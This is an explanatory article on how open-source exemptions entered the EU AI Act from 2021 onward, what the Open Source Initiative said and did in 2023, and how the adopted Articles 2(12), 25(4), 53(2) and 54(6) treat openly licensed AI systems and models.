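# The Open Source Initiative and the open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

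## How open source entered the draft AI Act, 2021 to June 2023

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a US non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of criteria for software licences, and approves the licences that meet it. The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It lifts certain duties from AI released under free and open-source licences. These exemptions gave the term "open source" legal consequences in AI, where nobody had settled its meaning. A European Parliament committee produced the first version of an exemption in September 2022.

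### A licence test and a three-part object

The OSI was founded in 1998, according to Muller and Rebrean's *AIA Trilogue Topics*, a commentary for the Dutch AI organisation ALLAI. It wrote the Open Source Definition, used it to draw up a list of approved licences, and later campaigned to keep the number of licences down. Under the Definition, a licence may not restrict who uses the software or for what purpose. A ban on military use, which lawyers call a field-of-use restriction, therefore disqualifies a licence. The OSI wants to secure four freedoms, which its EU policy analyst, Jordan Maris (2024), lists in *Open Source in EU policy* as the freedoms to use, study, modify and share software.

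The test suits software because programmers write and change a program in source code, so someone with the code and a licence to alter it has most of what she needs. An AI model consists of code, trained parameters and training data, and its maker can publish one of these and withhold the others. Suppose a company trains an image generator on films and publishes the parameters, the long list of numbers that training produced, under a software licence that the OSI approved years ago. Anyone may then run, copy and adjust the generator. But the parameters come with no list of the films, and without the films and the training code, no outsider can rebuild the model with some of the films left out. The company has used an approved licence while withholding much of what a person would need to study the model.

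### The Commission and Council drafts

The AI Act bases its rules on risk. Recital 14 of the Commission's proposal, which the European Parliament later left almost unchanged, set out a plan to ban certain practices (Title II of the draft), put requirements on high-risk systems (Title III), and require transparency about what some other systems are (Title IV). High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a loan or a job. Their providers must, among other things, manage risks, check training data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight.

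For a law like the AI Act, the European Commission drafts a proposal, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position on it. The two then negotiate the final text in private meetings called trilogues, with the Commission mediating.

The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. In the master's thesis *Open-Source AI and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schranz (2023) traced open source through 29 official positions and opinions and found no mention of it in that first draft. The draft therefore had no exemption for open source. Article 3 defined a provider as someone who develops a system to put it on the market or into service "whether for payment or free of charge", so a volunteer who gave away a high-risk system would have had the same duties as a company that sold one. Schranz also reads the draft's definition of a distributor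 as broad enough to include GitHub, where many developers share their code. However, the duties depended on high-risk uses. Open Future, a group that advocates open source, pointed out in December 2022 that a system able to do many tasks fell outside the proposal unless it could serve as a high-risk system or as part of one.

The Council closed that gap and introduced the words "open source" into the draft, but to cover such software rather than exempt it. Agence Europe reported that on 17 May 2022 the member states discussed a French presidency draft on general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems for broad functions such as speech recognition. The definition included systems put on the market as open-source software. Schranz found that the position the Council later adopted also included them. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) dates the adoption to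 6 December 2022.

The Council did write exceptions for general-purpose systems. They covered systems built only for research, systems that could not serve a high-risk use, systems whose provider had ruled out high-risk uses, and small and medium-sized companies. None of them turned on openness. Open Future thought that a developer might meet the condition about ruling out high-risk uses with an Open RAIL licence, a type that forbids listed uses, though it doubted that anyone could enforce this. There is a further difficulty. A licence with such terms contains field-of-use restrictions and would fail the Open Source Definition, so a larger developer who took this route would have given up the OSI's sense of the word in order to escape the rules. (Schranz describes the exclusion as going into the instructions that accompany the system, which would leave the licence alone.)

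### The legal affairs committee's exemption

The European Parliament's first open-source exemption appears in the *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (12 September 2022), for which the German member Axel Voss was rapporteur. The committee advised the two committees in charge of the file and could not set Parliament's position. Under its proposed Article 2(4a), the Act would not apply to open-source AI systems until someone put them into service or made them available for payment. Payment included fees for technical support, which is awkward because selling support is a common way to make a living from free software.

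The committee argued in Recital 57b that open-source licences leave liability with the user by default, so the provider's obligations should pass to whoever puts the system into service. A hospital that downloaded and used an open-source diagnostic system, for example, would take on the provider's duties instead of the system's developers. The committee also cited Commission research estimating that open-source software contributes €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP.

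This opinion also tried to define the term. Article 3(1b) described open-source AI systems as "AI systems, including test and training data, or trained models", distributed under open licences. The "or" makes it unclear whether the developer has to release the data or can release a trained model alone. The committee did not say what makes a licence open or refer to the OSI's list. Parliament's final position dropped the definition.

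In a February 2025 talk at FOSDEM, a conference of open-source developers in Brussels, Maris traced the exemption to a question he had asked as a young policy adviser in the Parliament. He said he sat in on the AI Act negotiations before ChatGPT existed and, as they drew to a close, "made the terrible mistake of asking, what about open source?" By his account, "we" exempted open source but did not draft the exemption precisely enough.

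Maris did not work for the OSI at the time. According to FOSDEM's biography of him, *Jordan Maris* (2025), he had spent the previous three years as an assistant to a member of the Parliament. The OSI announced his arrival in *Jordan Maris joins OSI* (2024), after the negotiations were over. If his question led to the exemption, the exemption came from inside Parliament and not from OSI lobbying.

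Maris's dating is partly right. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eleven weeks after the date of the committee's exemption. But Parliament's negotiations as a whole were far from over by then. Agence Europe reported that on 30 June 2022 the two lead committees were still debating some 3,000 amendments, and they did not vote until May 2023. His account could be consistent if he meant the work on the legal affairs opinion, which did end before ChatGPT's release. This reading is a guess, because the opinion names Voss but no staff, and Maris did not say which committee's talks he meant. He was also not the first to bring open source into the negotiations, since the Council presidency's draft of May 2022 already mentioned it, though to include it rather than exempt it.

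GitHub may also have had some influence. It wrote in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that it had represented open-source developers in EU deliberations since 2021 and had recommended a tailored exemption to Parliament. The GitHub letter that Schranz analysed dates from 20 October 2022, five weeks after the legal affairs opinion, so it cannot have prompted the committee's clause, although earlier conversations might have.

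### Parliament's text of June 2023

Developers had begun to worry in public by then. Open Future traced the debate to an August 2022 post in which Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argued that the EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI was counterproductive. Two large models that anyone could download, the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion, had come out that summer. The argument was that loose teams of volunteers would struggle to comply with rules written for companies and might face liability for uses they could not control. Advocates called this a chilling effect, but their prediction about how developers would behave could not be tested in 2022 because no such law was in force.

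Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) asked for tailored treatment of general-purpose AI and of the sharing of open-source tools. GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, argued the developers' case at a policy summit in Brussels on 3 February in *Europe’s chance to be a leader in the age of AI* (2023). A broad coalition of civil society groups, by contrast, insisted that the Act keep general-purpose systems within its scope and impose meaningful obligations.

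The lead committees adopted their report on 11 May 2023, and on 14 June the full Parliament approved its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The exemption, in Article 2(5e), left openly licensed "AI components" outside the Act unless a provider put them on the market or into service as part of a high-risk system or a system under Title II or IV. Its final sentence denied the exemption to foundation models, which Article 3(1c) defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

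The move from "systems" to "components" matters for who has to comply. In *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act* (2023), Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, took a component to be a model, a dataset or code. His example was an open model used in a system that runs a power station. The system is high-risk, and whoever deploys the model has to comply. The developer who published the model would in principle have no obligations, because recital 12c exempted developers of open components from requirements aimed at the AI value chain and only encouraged them to document their work, for example with model cards (short standard descriptions of a model).

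Foundation models had a regime of their own in Article 28b, which applied whether a provider sold the model as a service or released it "under free and open source licences". Before making the model available the provider had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document those that remained;
- use only datasets that had gone through suitable data governance, including checks for bias;
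- test the model, with independent experts involved, for properties such as predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- reduce energy use and make it possible to measure;
- write extensive technical documentation and keep it for ten years;
- set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Makers of generative AI had more to do under Article 28b(4), including a public summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

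It is unclear whether these obligations applied to a lab that simply uploaded a model for free. Article 28b applied before a provider made a model available on the market or put it into service, but according to recital 12b, posting open-source AI components on an open repository was neither "placing on the market" nor "putting into service". In Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), Paul Keller called the text ambiguous on this point. One can reconcile the two provisions by reading Article 28b as covering open models released with the signs of commercial activity listed in recital 12b, such as charging for support or running a platform that earns money from other services. But a recital only guides the reading of an article, and a cautious developer would not have relied on it.

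Opinions of the exemption differed widely. In *EU* (2023), a statement from the day of the vote, the Free Software Foundation Europe welcomed a "far-reaching exemption" for non-profits and for small projects up to the size of micro-enterprises, and wanted Parliament to defend it in the trilogue. Article 2(5e) contains no such test of size or status. The exemption depends on the licence and on what the component goes into, and micro-enterprises come up only in recital 12b, where charges between them do not count as commercial activity. Keller doubted that the exemption reached anything beyond components that do nothing by themselves, since Title IV covered systems that interact directly with people. That seems too pessimistic. An open model that spots disease in crops would be neither a foundation model nor, in most uses, high-risk, and a component stays exempt until a provider builds it into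 a system that is not exempt. But the models that had set off the debate, including BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, were the most likely to fall outside the exemption.

### What the trilogue inherited

Developers therefore entered the trilogue with an exemption, but with most of their original complaint unresolved. LAION, a network that promotes open AI research, had already written to Parliament that spring. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) summarizes LAION's warning that uniform rules, which in effect treated every foundation model as high-risk, could make open development in Europe impossible and leave European scientists dependent on a few foreign firms. LAION asked for requirements proportionate to risk, exemptions from rules meant for closed models sold as a service, and public computing facilities. Keller objected to the cost and vagueness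 of the rules. He counted the word "appropriate" six times in Article 28b and thought only the largest companies could comply. He proposed basic duties for all open foundation models, with further duties for those deployed at scale or sold.

Muller and Rebrean objected from the other side. They argued that "open source" had no clear definition and that "open source AI components" was even less clear, since a component might be source code, a dataset, a model or a training process. In their view, an exemption on those terms would create legal uncertainty and invite companies to claim an open-source status they did not deserve. This goes too far for software, because people use the OSI's Definition and its list of licences, even if no EU law refers to them. The objection is much stronger for AI, and Muller and Rebrean could cite the OSI itself, which had opened a process to define open-source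 AI on 7 June 2023, a week before Parliament voted.

They also had a practical worry. If an exempt dataset is unrepresentative, the discrimination appears later, in the high-risk system trained on it. The builder of that system must then bring the dataset up to a standard its author never had to meet, which may be impossible. This argument does not depend on definitions, and recital 12c made it harder to rebut because it only encouraged developers to provide the information the builder needed.

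If lawmakers did create an exemption, Muller and Rebrean wanted a strict definition of the components it covered, a separate decision on each obligation, and a way to intervene when an exempt component became too dangerous. Muñoz Ferrandis wanted a clearer framework for open source but, like them, did not offer a definition. In a disclaimer at the foot of his column, he wrote that he used "open source AI" for simplicity, to mean open development and licensing in general.

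## What the OSI said and did about the AI Act in 2023

While Parliament was working on its exemption, the OSI and others complained that nobody had settled what "open source AI" meant, and the OSI set out to write a definition. It does not appear to have asked lawmakers for any particular wording in the AI Act. Most of its work in Brussels that year was on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and other products with digital elements.

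### January to April

The OSI had few people working on policy. Deb Bryant had covered the United States since the second half of 2022, and Simon Phipps covered Europe. In a January newsletter, *2023, governments scrutinize Open Source* (2023), the executive director, Stefano Maffulli, wrote that the OSI still had to raise the money for a full-time policy manager. He expected governments to make more policy on AI, but he listed the Cyber Resilience Act and a similar regulation in the US among the most urgent tasks. He mentioned the AI Act only in an appeal for members, as one of the "crucial issues" that policy staff could explain to the community, and did not ask for any changes to the draft.

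Bryant and Phipps spoke on a panel at the EU Open Source Policy Summit in Brussels on 3 February. The abstract, which the OSI reprinted in its *2023 in review*, named the AI Act, the Copyright Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act as laws that had created "unintended regulatory risk" for open-source software. It did not identify the provision of the AI Act at fault or suggest a remedy, beyond asking how lawmakers could take account of developers. Trust-IT Services (2023), in a summary of the summit, reported special concern about the Cyber Resilience Act. It called the AI Act "crucial", described it as a chance for European leadership in "values-based software", and said it should be "fair and balanced" towards the open-source community, but named no provision to change. GitHub's chief executive was more specific in his speech in Brussels that day, calling for developers to be exempt.

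The OSI's longest comment on the AI Act that year was *Things I learned at Brussels to the Bay*, Maffulli's April report on a conference at Berkeley. Kilian Gross, who led the European Commission's unit on AI policy, explained the Act's risk-based approach there. Maffulli noticed how often Gross said he hoped tools for checking AI systems would exist, and doubted they would be ready within the Commission's two-year timeframe. The law professor Pamela Samuelson, who was sceptical that AI needed its own law, suggested going through existing laws on privacy, discrimination and copyright one by one to see what they failed to cover. Maffulli called her proposal "brilliant". The idea would count against having an AI Act at all if followed through, but Maffulli did not draw this conclusion and proposed no amendment.

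In the same report, Maffulli wrote that open-source developers "are not considered a separate category of actors to be heard". He wrote this after asking Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, whether academics and non-profits had a part in the discussions about AI legislation. She answered that the discussion had begun with academia and was open to anyone interested. His remark is therefore evidence about California, and at most about how legislators in general see open source, not about Brussels in particular.

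### A definition instead of an amendment

In the Open Source Initiative's *Regulatory language cannot be the same for all software*, Phipps discussed as a group the draft laws then circulating in Brussels, without naming the AI Act. A company that sells proprietary software usually builds it, pays for it and collects the revenue, so a law can treat the two as a single target. Open-source contributors may have no contract with one another except the licence, which disclaims all warranties and gives nobody a way to pay them. A business that puts their program on the market may never have dealt with them. Phipps concluded that a legal duty should fall only on the party whose own action triggers it.

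This principle would support recital 12c of Parliament's text, which exempted developers of open components from duties towards the companies that built them into products. It applies less well to large models, because one company often trains such a model, pays for the training and sets the terms of release, which is close to Phipps's description of proprietary software. A model from a broad research collaboration, such as BLOOM, fits his argument better.

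In the middle of 2023, Maffulli addressed the exemption itself in another newsletter, *Now is the time to define Open Source AI* (2023), writing that one draft of the Act tried to make exceptions for open-source AI "but nobody knows what that means". This was a little unfair to the drafters, who had specified what kinds of things the draft covered. Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption* (2023), a coalition letter from April, quotes the text as it stood on 23 March, which described free and open-source licences as allowing people to run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve software, models and data, all of which it called "components". But the draft did not specify whether someone who released a model also had to release the data, so Maffulli was right on that question.

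He called on "the community" to define the term for regulators, developers, lawyers, researchers and users, but did not propose better wording to Parliament. He also announced a public consultation and a series of webinars that would run into 2024, so lawmakers could not count on having the definition before they finished the Act.

The Open Source Initiative's work on defining open AI began with a four-hour meeting at Mozilla's offices in San Francisco. According to its July recap, *Towards a definition of “Open Artificial Intelligence”* (2023), the participants came from organisations including Creative Commons, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Internet Archive, but did not represent their employers. They listed over 20 reasons for having a definition, including reducing confusion for policymakers. The recap does not mention the AI Act, but it warns that someone else may define "open" first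 if the community waits.

Most participants thought a definition should not allow field-of-use restrictions. One gave the example of Stable Diffusion, whose licence, the participant said, banned medical applications. Researchers trying to reconstruct mental images from the brain activity of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, would break the licence by using the model, and they did not have the millions of dollars needed to train their own. Several participants sympathised with the ethical aims of such restrictions, but the consensus was that a licence is the wrong way to enforce them. The argument has some force, because a developer who lists banned uses cannot foresee every good use the list will also ban. But it doesn't settle who should prevent the harmful uses, and a law like the AI Act is one obvious candidate.

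The participants agreed less about data. Some wanted to know what had shaped a model, while others worried about exposing medical records, or about the bias that would follow if people withheld theirs. Maffulli put the question to about 40 people at a conference in Portland that month, as he describes in the Open Source Initiative's *Takeaways from the “Defining Open AI” community workshop* (2023). They readily agreed that all the code in an open system must be open source, and nearly agreed that nobody should restrict who uses the trained parameters or how. They split on training data. Some developers said they could modify a model without the original data if they had a precise enough description of it, while others compared the data to source code and the model to the compiled program that a user runs. Under the second view, most of the models that the first group would accept would not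 count as open source, so an exemption that depended on that term would cover far fewer models.

In July the OSI also objected when Meta called its Llama 2 model open source. Its statement, *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, cites the clauses of the Open Source Definition that forbid discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. The statement leaves open whether the term can apply to a large language model at all. It applies the OSI's general rule to one company's licence and makes no request about the AI Act.

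### The autumn

Two later posts have titles that suggest a policy position on AI. "To trust AI, it must be open and transparent. Period" is by Heather Meeker of OSS Capital, and the OSI labelled it "sponsor opinion". Meeker argued that people cannot trust a system they cannot inspect, and that voters should have the right to demand openness when governments use AI. She did not name the AI Act, and she answered her own question about what open-source AI is with "we don't know yet". The OSI's annual review lists the other post, "Driving the global conversation about 'Open Source AI'", under advocacy rather than policy.

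Phipps next argued, in the Open Source Initiative's *Modern EU policies need the voices of the fourth sector*, that EU institutions consult business, labour and consumers, but that open-source developers belong to none of these groups because they may act as all three at once. He wanted the Commission to open its consultations and expert groups to this "fourth sector", and cited the Cyber Resilience Act as an example of the harm done without such consultation. His argument isn't specific to that law, so it would apply to the AI Act too, but by then the Commission had long since published its AI proposal, and Parliament and the Council were considering the text.

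The OSI devoted one session of its autumn webinar series to the AI Act. The speaker, Katharina Koerner of the Tech Diplomacy Network, covered the definition of components, the research exception and proportionate duties for foundation models, according to the OSI's *Perspectives on Open Source Regulation in the upcoming EU AI Act*. She came from outside the OSI, and her recommendations were her own.

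By November, with the trilogue under way, Phipps was citing the Act as a reason to define open AI quickly. In slides for a conference in Bolzano, *Regulation, AI and the State of Software Freedom in Europe*, he quoted under the heading "Why now" the sentence in which Parliament extended the duties on foundation models to those released under free and open-source licences. He did not ask anyone to change it. On other slides, he listed ten EU files that affected free software, with the Cyber Resilience Act first and the AI Act fifth, and told the audience that regulation is inevitable and that they "can't opt out".

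### The Cyber Resilience Act

The annual review lists 20 posts from 2023 under policy and standards. Seven have the Cyber Resilience Act in the title and none has the AI Act. The OSI was slightly more interested in the AI Act than these titles suggest. Maffulli's Berkeley report and mid-year newsletter both discuss it, but the review counts them as advocacy.

From January 2023, the OSI specifically recommended that the Cyber Resilience Act exclude all activity before the commercial deployment of software. It also wanted only those who benefit directly and commercially from the deployment to be responsible for the CE mark, by which a supplier attests that a product meets EU requirements. In April, the OSI and twelve other organisations signed an open letter warning of a "chilling effect" on open source, as ITPro's *What's the EU's problem with open source?* reported. The OSI repeated its recommendation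 as the law entered its last legislative phase. OpenForum Europe coordinated regular meetings between representatives of several open-source organisations, many of whom travelled to see lawmakers in person.

Early the next year, the OSI reported in *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!* that lawmakers had "accepted and implemented" its recommendation. The OSI was describing the success of its own lobbying, and many other groups had pressed for similar changes. But the Python Software Foundation and the Eclipse Foundation also found the final text much improved. Anyone can compare the OSI's recommendation with that law, but there is no such request to compare with the AI Act.

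One of the OSI's statements on the Cyber Resilience Act, *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*, seems to bear on the AI Act as well. In it, the OSI rejected an exclusion for open-source software as such, because this would create a loophole for openwashing, the practice of calling something open source when it denies users the freedoms the label implies. It wanted lawmakers to exclude the open development of software instead. Muller and Rebrean had a similar worry about Parliament's exemption for AI components. But the OSI's statement was not a position on the AI Act. It was about software, and regulators could already use the OSI's own Definition to determine which software was open source.

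A web search found no submission, proposed amendment or recorded meeting on the AI Act by the OSI in 2023. The search did not cover the EU's own registers of feedback, lobbying and meetings, which could still hold one, and staff who were in Brussels for the Cyber Resilience Act may well have discussed both laws. The earliest formal role found was in August 2024, when the OSI applied to help draft a code of practice under the Act, according to its *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*.

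### What other organisations asked for

Other open-source organisations did propose wording. In the April letter, Open Future and seven others, including GitHub, Hugging Face, Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe, asked four members of Parliament to delete the sentence that denied the exemption to general-purpose models. To show the burden it would create, they cited EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that had released 16 language models for research, each with 154 versions saved during training. If every version counted as a model, the group would have to make nearly 2,500 entries in the EU database. Parliament kept the sentence. The OSI did not sign the letter, although it was working with OpenForum Europe on the other law.

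Six of the eight signatories (GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future) tried again on 26 July with a position paper for the trilogue, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Again the OSI was not among them. They asked lawmakers to:

- define "AI components", a term that Parliament had used without defining it;
- make clear that developing open-source components together and posting them in public repositories does not subject developers to the Act;
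- keep the AI Office that Parliament had proposed, with some changes, and have it work with open-source developers;
- allow limited testing in real-world conditions under the research exception, so that researchers could offer public demonstrations of their systems;
- set proportionate requirements for foundation models.

In the last request, the coalition dropped its April call for a full exemption for open foundation models, as Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) explained. The coalition proposed that every foundation model on the market or in service meet basic duties on risk assessment, data governance and technical documentation, along with Parliament's rules for generative AI. The remaining duties would apply only to commercial models and to those above a threshold that the AI Office would set and review.

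The coalition had practical reasons for dividing the duties there. A quality management system is designed for a finished product and staff who know the law. Volunteers often train on computers that belong to someone else, so only the owner can measure the energy used. EleutherAI existed for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, and it is hard to say who in such a group would keep documents for ten years. These objections are more convincing than the general warnings about innovation, because each concerns a duty that a volunteer project could not carry out even if it wanted to. The proposal is less consistent on outside experts, because the coalition objects to the cost of involving them but leaves Article 28b(2)(a), which calls for them, among the basic duties for everyone.

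The six did not ask the EU to define "open source". They noted that definitions of open-source AI were "not yet fixed" and linked to the OSI's consultation. They also presented BLOOM as a model of open development, while mentioning that its licence is a Responsible AI License. The OSI's Definition would rule out that licence. This difference could have kept the OSI from signing, but this is a guess, and the OSI may have just been busy with the Cyber Resilience Act.

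Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made the clearest request to write the OSI's standard into the Act. Its *Openness and AI*, published within days of the coalition's paper, recommended that anything claiming special treatment as open source should carry a licence aligned with the OSI's definition. It said that if legislators also wanted to favour models with restricted uses, they should do so explicitly and leave the meaning of "open source" alone. Mozilla wanted the law to state the minimum components a developer had to release, such as model weights and training data. It also asked for criteria, such as revenue, for deciding when a project had become commercial.

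This would have kept Llama 2 out of any exemption for open source. But Mozilla could cite only the OSI's definition for software, which the people at the OSI's first meeting had generally agreed did not cover AI. Mozilla also needed the separate list of components, because a licence test can exclude a model whose licence restricts its use but can't determine how much of the data a developer must publish. It left the contents of that list to the legislators. In its letter of 10 August to Parliament's negotiators, *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), Mozilla was more cautious. It asked for proportionate duties on AI under free and open-source licences "as well as other permissive licenses", and did not mention the OSI.

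### The OSI's positions in 2023

| Position | When and where | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act creates unintended risk for open-source software | February, panel abstract | Specific to the AI Act, though the abstract makes the same criticism of two other laws |
| The tools needed to enforce the Act may not be ready in time | April, Berkeley report | Specific to the AI Act |
| The exception for "open source AI" is unclear, and the community should define the term | Mid-2023 newsletter | Specific to the AI Act; no legal wording proposed |
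| A duty should fall only on the party whose action triggers it | First half of 2023, Phipps's post | General |
| An open-source licence may not restrict users or fields of use | July, statement on Llama 2 | General |
| The Commission should consult the "fourth sector" | Later in 2023, Phipps's post | General, with the Cyber Resilience Act as the example |
| The law should exclude all activity before commercial deployment | From January | Another law: the Cyber Resilience Act |
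| The law should not exclude open-source software as such | Last legislative phase | Another law: the Cyber Resilience Act |

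## The exemptions in the adopted law, compared with the OSI's positions

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. Parliament had earlier excluded all foundation models from its open-source exemption, however openly they were released. The negotiators gave open models a limited exemption and withheld it only from the most powerful ones. They wrote their own conditions instead of referring to the OSI's list of approved licences or waiting for its definition of open-source AI, which was still ten months from release.

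### The December 2023 compromise

The outline was public two days before the deal. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv, which had seen a compromise document. Under that document, any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) would automatically count as posing "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act would not apply to free and open-source models with public parameters, except for its rules on copyright, training-data summaries, systemic risk and "responsibilities along the AI value chain".

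Paul Keller analysed the deal a week later in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023). The negotiators had taken the term "general-purpose AI model" from the Council and the idea of mandatory duties from Parliament. Ordinary models kept duties on documentation, transparency and copyright, but most of the duties in Parliament's Article 28b, such as quality management, no longer applied to them. Keller found this arrangement very similar to the two tiers that Open Future and five other organisations had proposed in July.

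The exemption narrowed while Parliament and the Council finished the technical work on the wording. The December draft exempted open models from the whole Act, with a few listed exceptions. The adopted Article 53(2) exempts them from two named duties and leaves everything else in force.

The adopted law contains no general definition of a free and open-source licence. Kazeeva (2026) suggests in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, an article in the law journal *i-lex*, that lawmakers may have left it out because they introduced the exemption late. But the legal affairs committee had proposed a definition of open-source AI systems in September 2022, and Parliament dropped it, so lack of time is at best part of the explanation.

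### Systems and components

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four open-source exemptions, in Articles 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6).

Article 2(12) sounds like the broadest exemption. According to the copy of *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act does not apply to an AI system released under a free and open-source licence unless the system is high-risk or falls under Article 5 or 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Article 50 sets transparency requirements. For example, users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers of image generators must mark the output as artificial.

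These exceptions cover nearly all of the Act's rules for systems. For example, a programmer who releases an open-source tool that sorts holiday photographs by landscape would have had almost no duties even if the tool were a commercial product, so the exemption relieves her of little beyond the Act's general provision on the AI literacy of staff. On this reading, the law firm Orrick is right to call the exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024).

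Lawmakers have since added to the list of bans without changing Article 2(12). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, prohibits systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose, as well as systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible and whose provider has no reasonable safeguards. An open licence does not exempt a system from the ban, because Article 2(12) does not protect systems that fall under Article 5. Under Recital 12 of the amendment, authorities judging whether a provider has done enough to correct misuse should consider how it released the system, including open-source releases. This matters to a developer who cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

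Under recital 97 in the official text from the Council of the European Union, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Someone who publishes only a model, a dataset or a tool therefore has to rely on the other exemptions.

Article 25(4), as consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the builder of a high-risk system and the suppliers of such parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the builder needs to comply. Those who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt. For example, the author of an open program for cleaning medical records need not sign a contract with every company that uses it in a diagnostic system. Recital 89, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 89*, only encourages such authors to supply model cards and data sheets.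 The builder is therefore still responsible for a dataset whose author need not explain it, which was Muller and Rebrean's objection to Parliament's text.

The open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. Article 53(2) frees the maker of an open general-purpose model from preparing information for the companies that build on it, but Article 25(4) requires the maker to have a written agreement with any such company whose system is high-risk. Those companies may have downloaded the model without contacting its maker, and the licence may be the only contract between them, as Phipps had pointed out about software. Nobody has had to solve this problem yet, because the amendment published in the Official Journal postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

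Other parts of Article 25 put the duties where Phipps wanted them. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must hand over documentation and help with testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An open-source developer who wants this exemption would have to put the statement in the documentation, because in the licence it would be a field-of-use restriction.

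### General-purpose models

Article 53(1) gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. They must:

- (a) keep technical documentation, which the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities can request;
- (b) give information to companies that build the model into their systems;
- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
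- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts providers of open models from the obligations in Article 53(1)(a) and (b) on two conditions (European Commission, *Article 53*). The licence must allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution" of the model, and the provider must publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

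Recital 104 explains why duties (c) and (d) remain. Releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data, as with the image generator trained on films, or about how the provider respected copyright.

Under Recital 102, a licence may also require users to credit the original provider and to pass the model on under the same or comparable terms. Recital 103 is stricter about money than the OSI's Definition, which permits anyone to sell open-source software. Under the recital, the exceptions should not benefit components that are sold or "otherwise monetised", including through technical support, a software platform or most uses of personal data. Transactions between microenterprises do not count, and neither does posting a component on an open repository in itself. As Kazeeva notes, the Act does not explain why a model should lose its exemption because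 its maker earns money from it. One possible reason is that a business with revenue can pay for documentation more easily than volunteers can, but the recital would also deny the exemption to a two-person firm that sells support to a hospital.

Under the adopted text, a lab that uploads a model for free can also have duties. Recital 97 lists direct download among the ways of placing a general-purpose model on the market, and the Act's definition of a provider includes those who charge nothing. Under Parliament's recital 12b, posting components on an open repository did not count as placing them on the market. The adopted recital 109 excludes people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes from the duties, and limits the duties of someone who fine-tunes a model to their changes.

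The last exemption concerns providers outside the EU, which must normally appoint a representative there. The representative checks the provider's compliance, keeps its technical documentation for ten years and deals with the authorities. Article 54(6), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts providers of open models from appointing one, on the same conditions as Article 53(2).

Kazeeva regards foreign providers as the real beneficiaries of the Act's exemptions, which she attributes to lobbying by large American companies. She cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in which 185 of 277 meetings on AI with members of Parliament in 2023 were with industry and trade associations. The count shows that industry had access to members, but it does not connect any meeting to Article 54(6). European providers also lose less than she implies, since they never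 needed a representative. But the exemption does make enforcement harder, because a foreign provider must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary, and the authorities have no one in the EU to ask for them.

### The same licence on a small and a large model

Suppose a lab in Canada releases two general-purpose language models under the same fully permissive licence. It publishes the weights and the required information for both and earns nothing from either. It trained one with 10^24 operations and the other with 10^26, and the threshold for systemic risk is 10^25.

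| Duty | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with authorities, Article 53(3) | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, Article 54 | No | Yes |
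| Further duties for systemic risk, Article 55 | No | Yes |
| Written agreements with builders of high-risk systems, Article 25(4), from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes | Yes |

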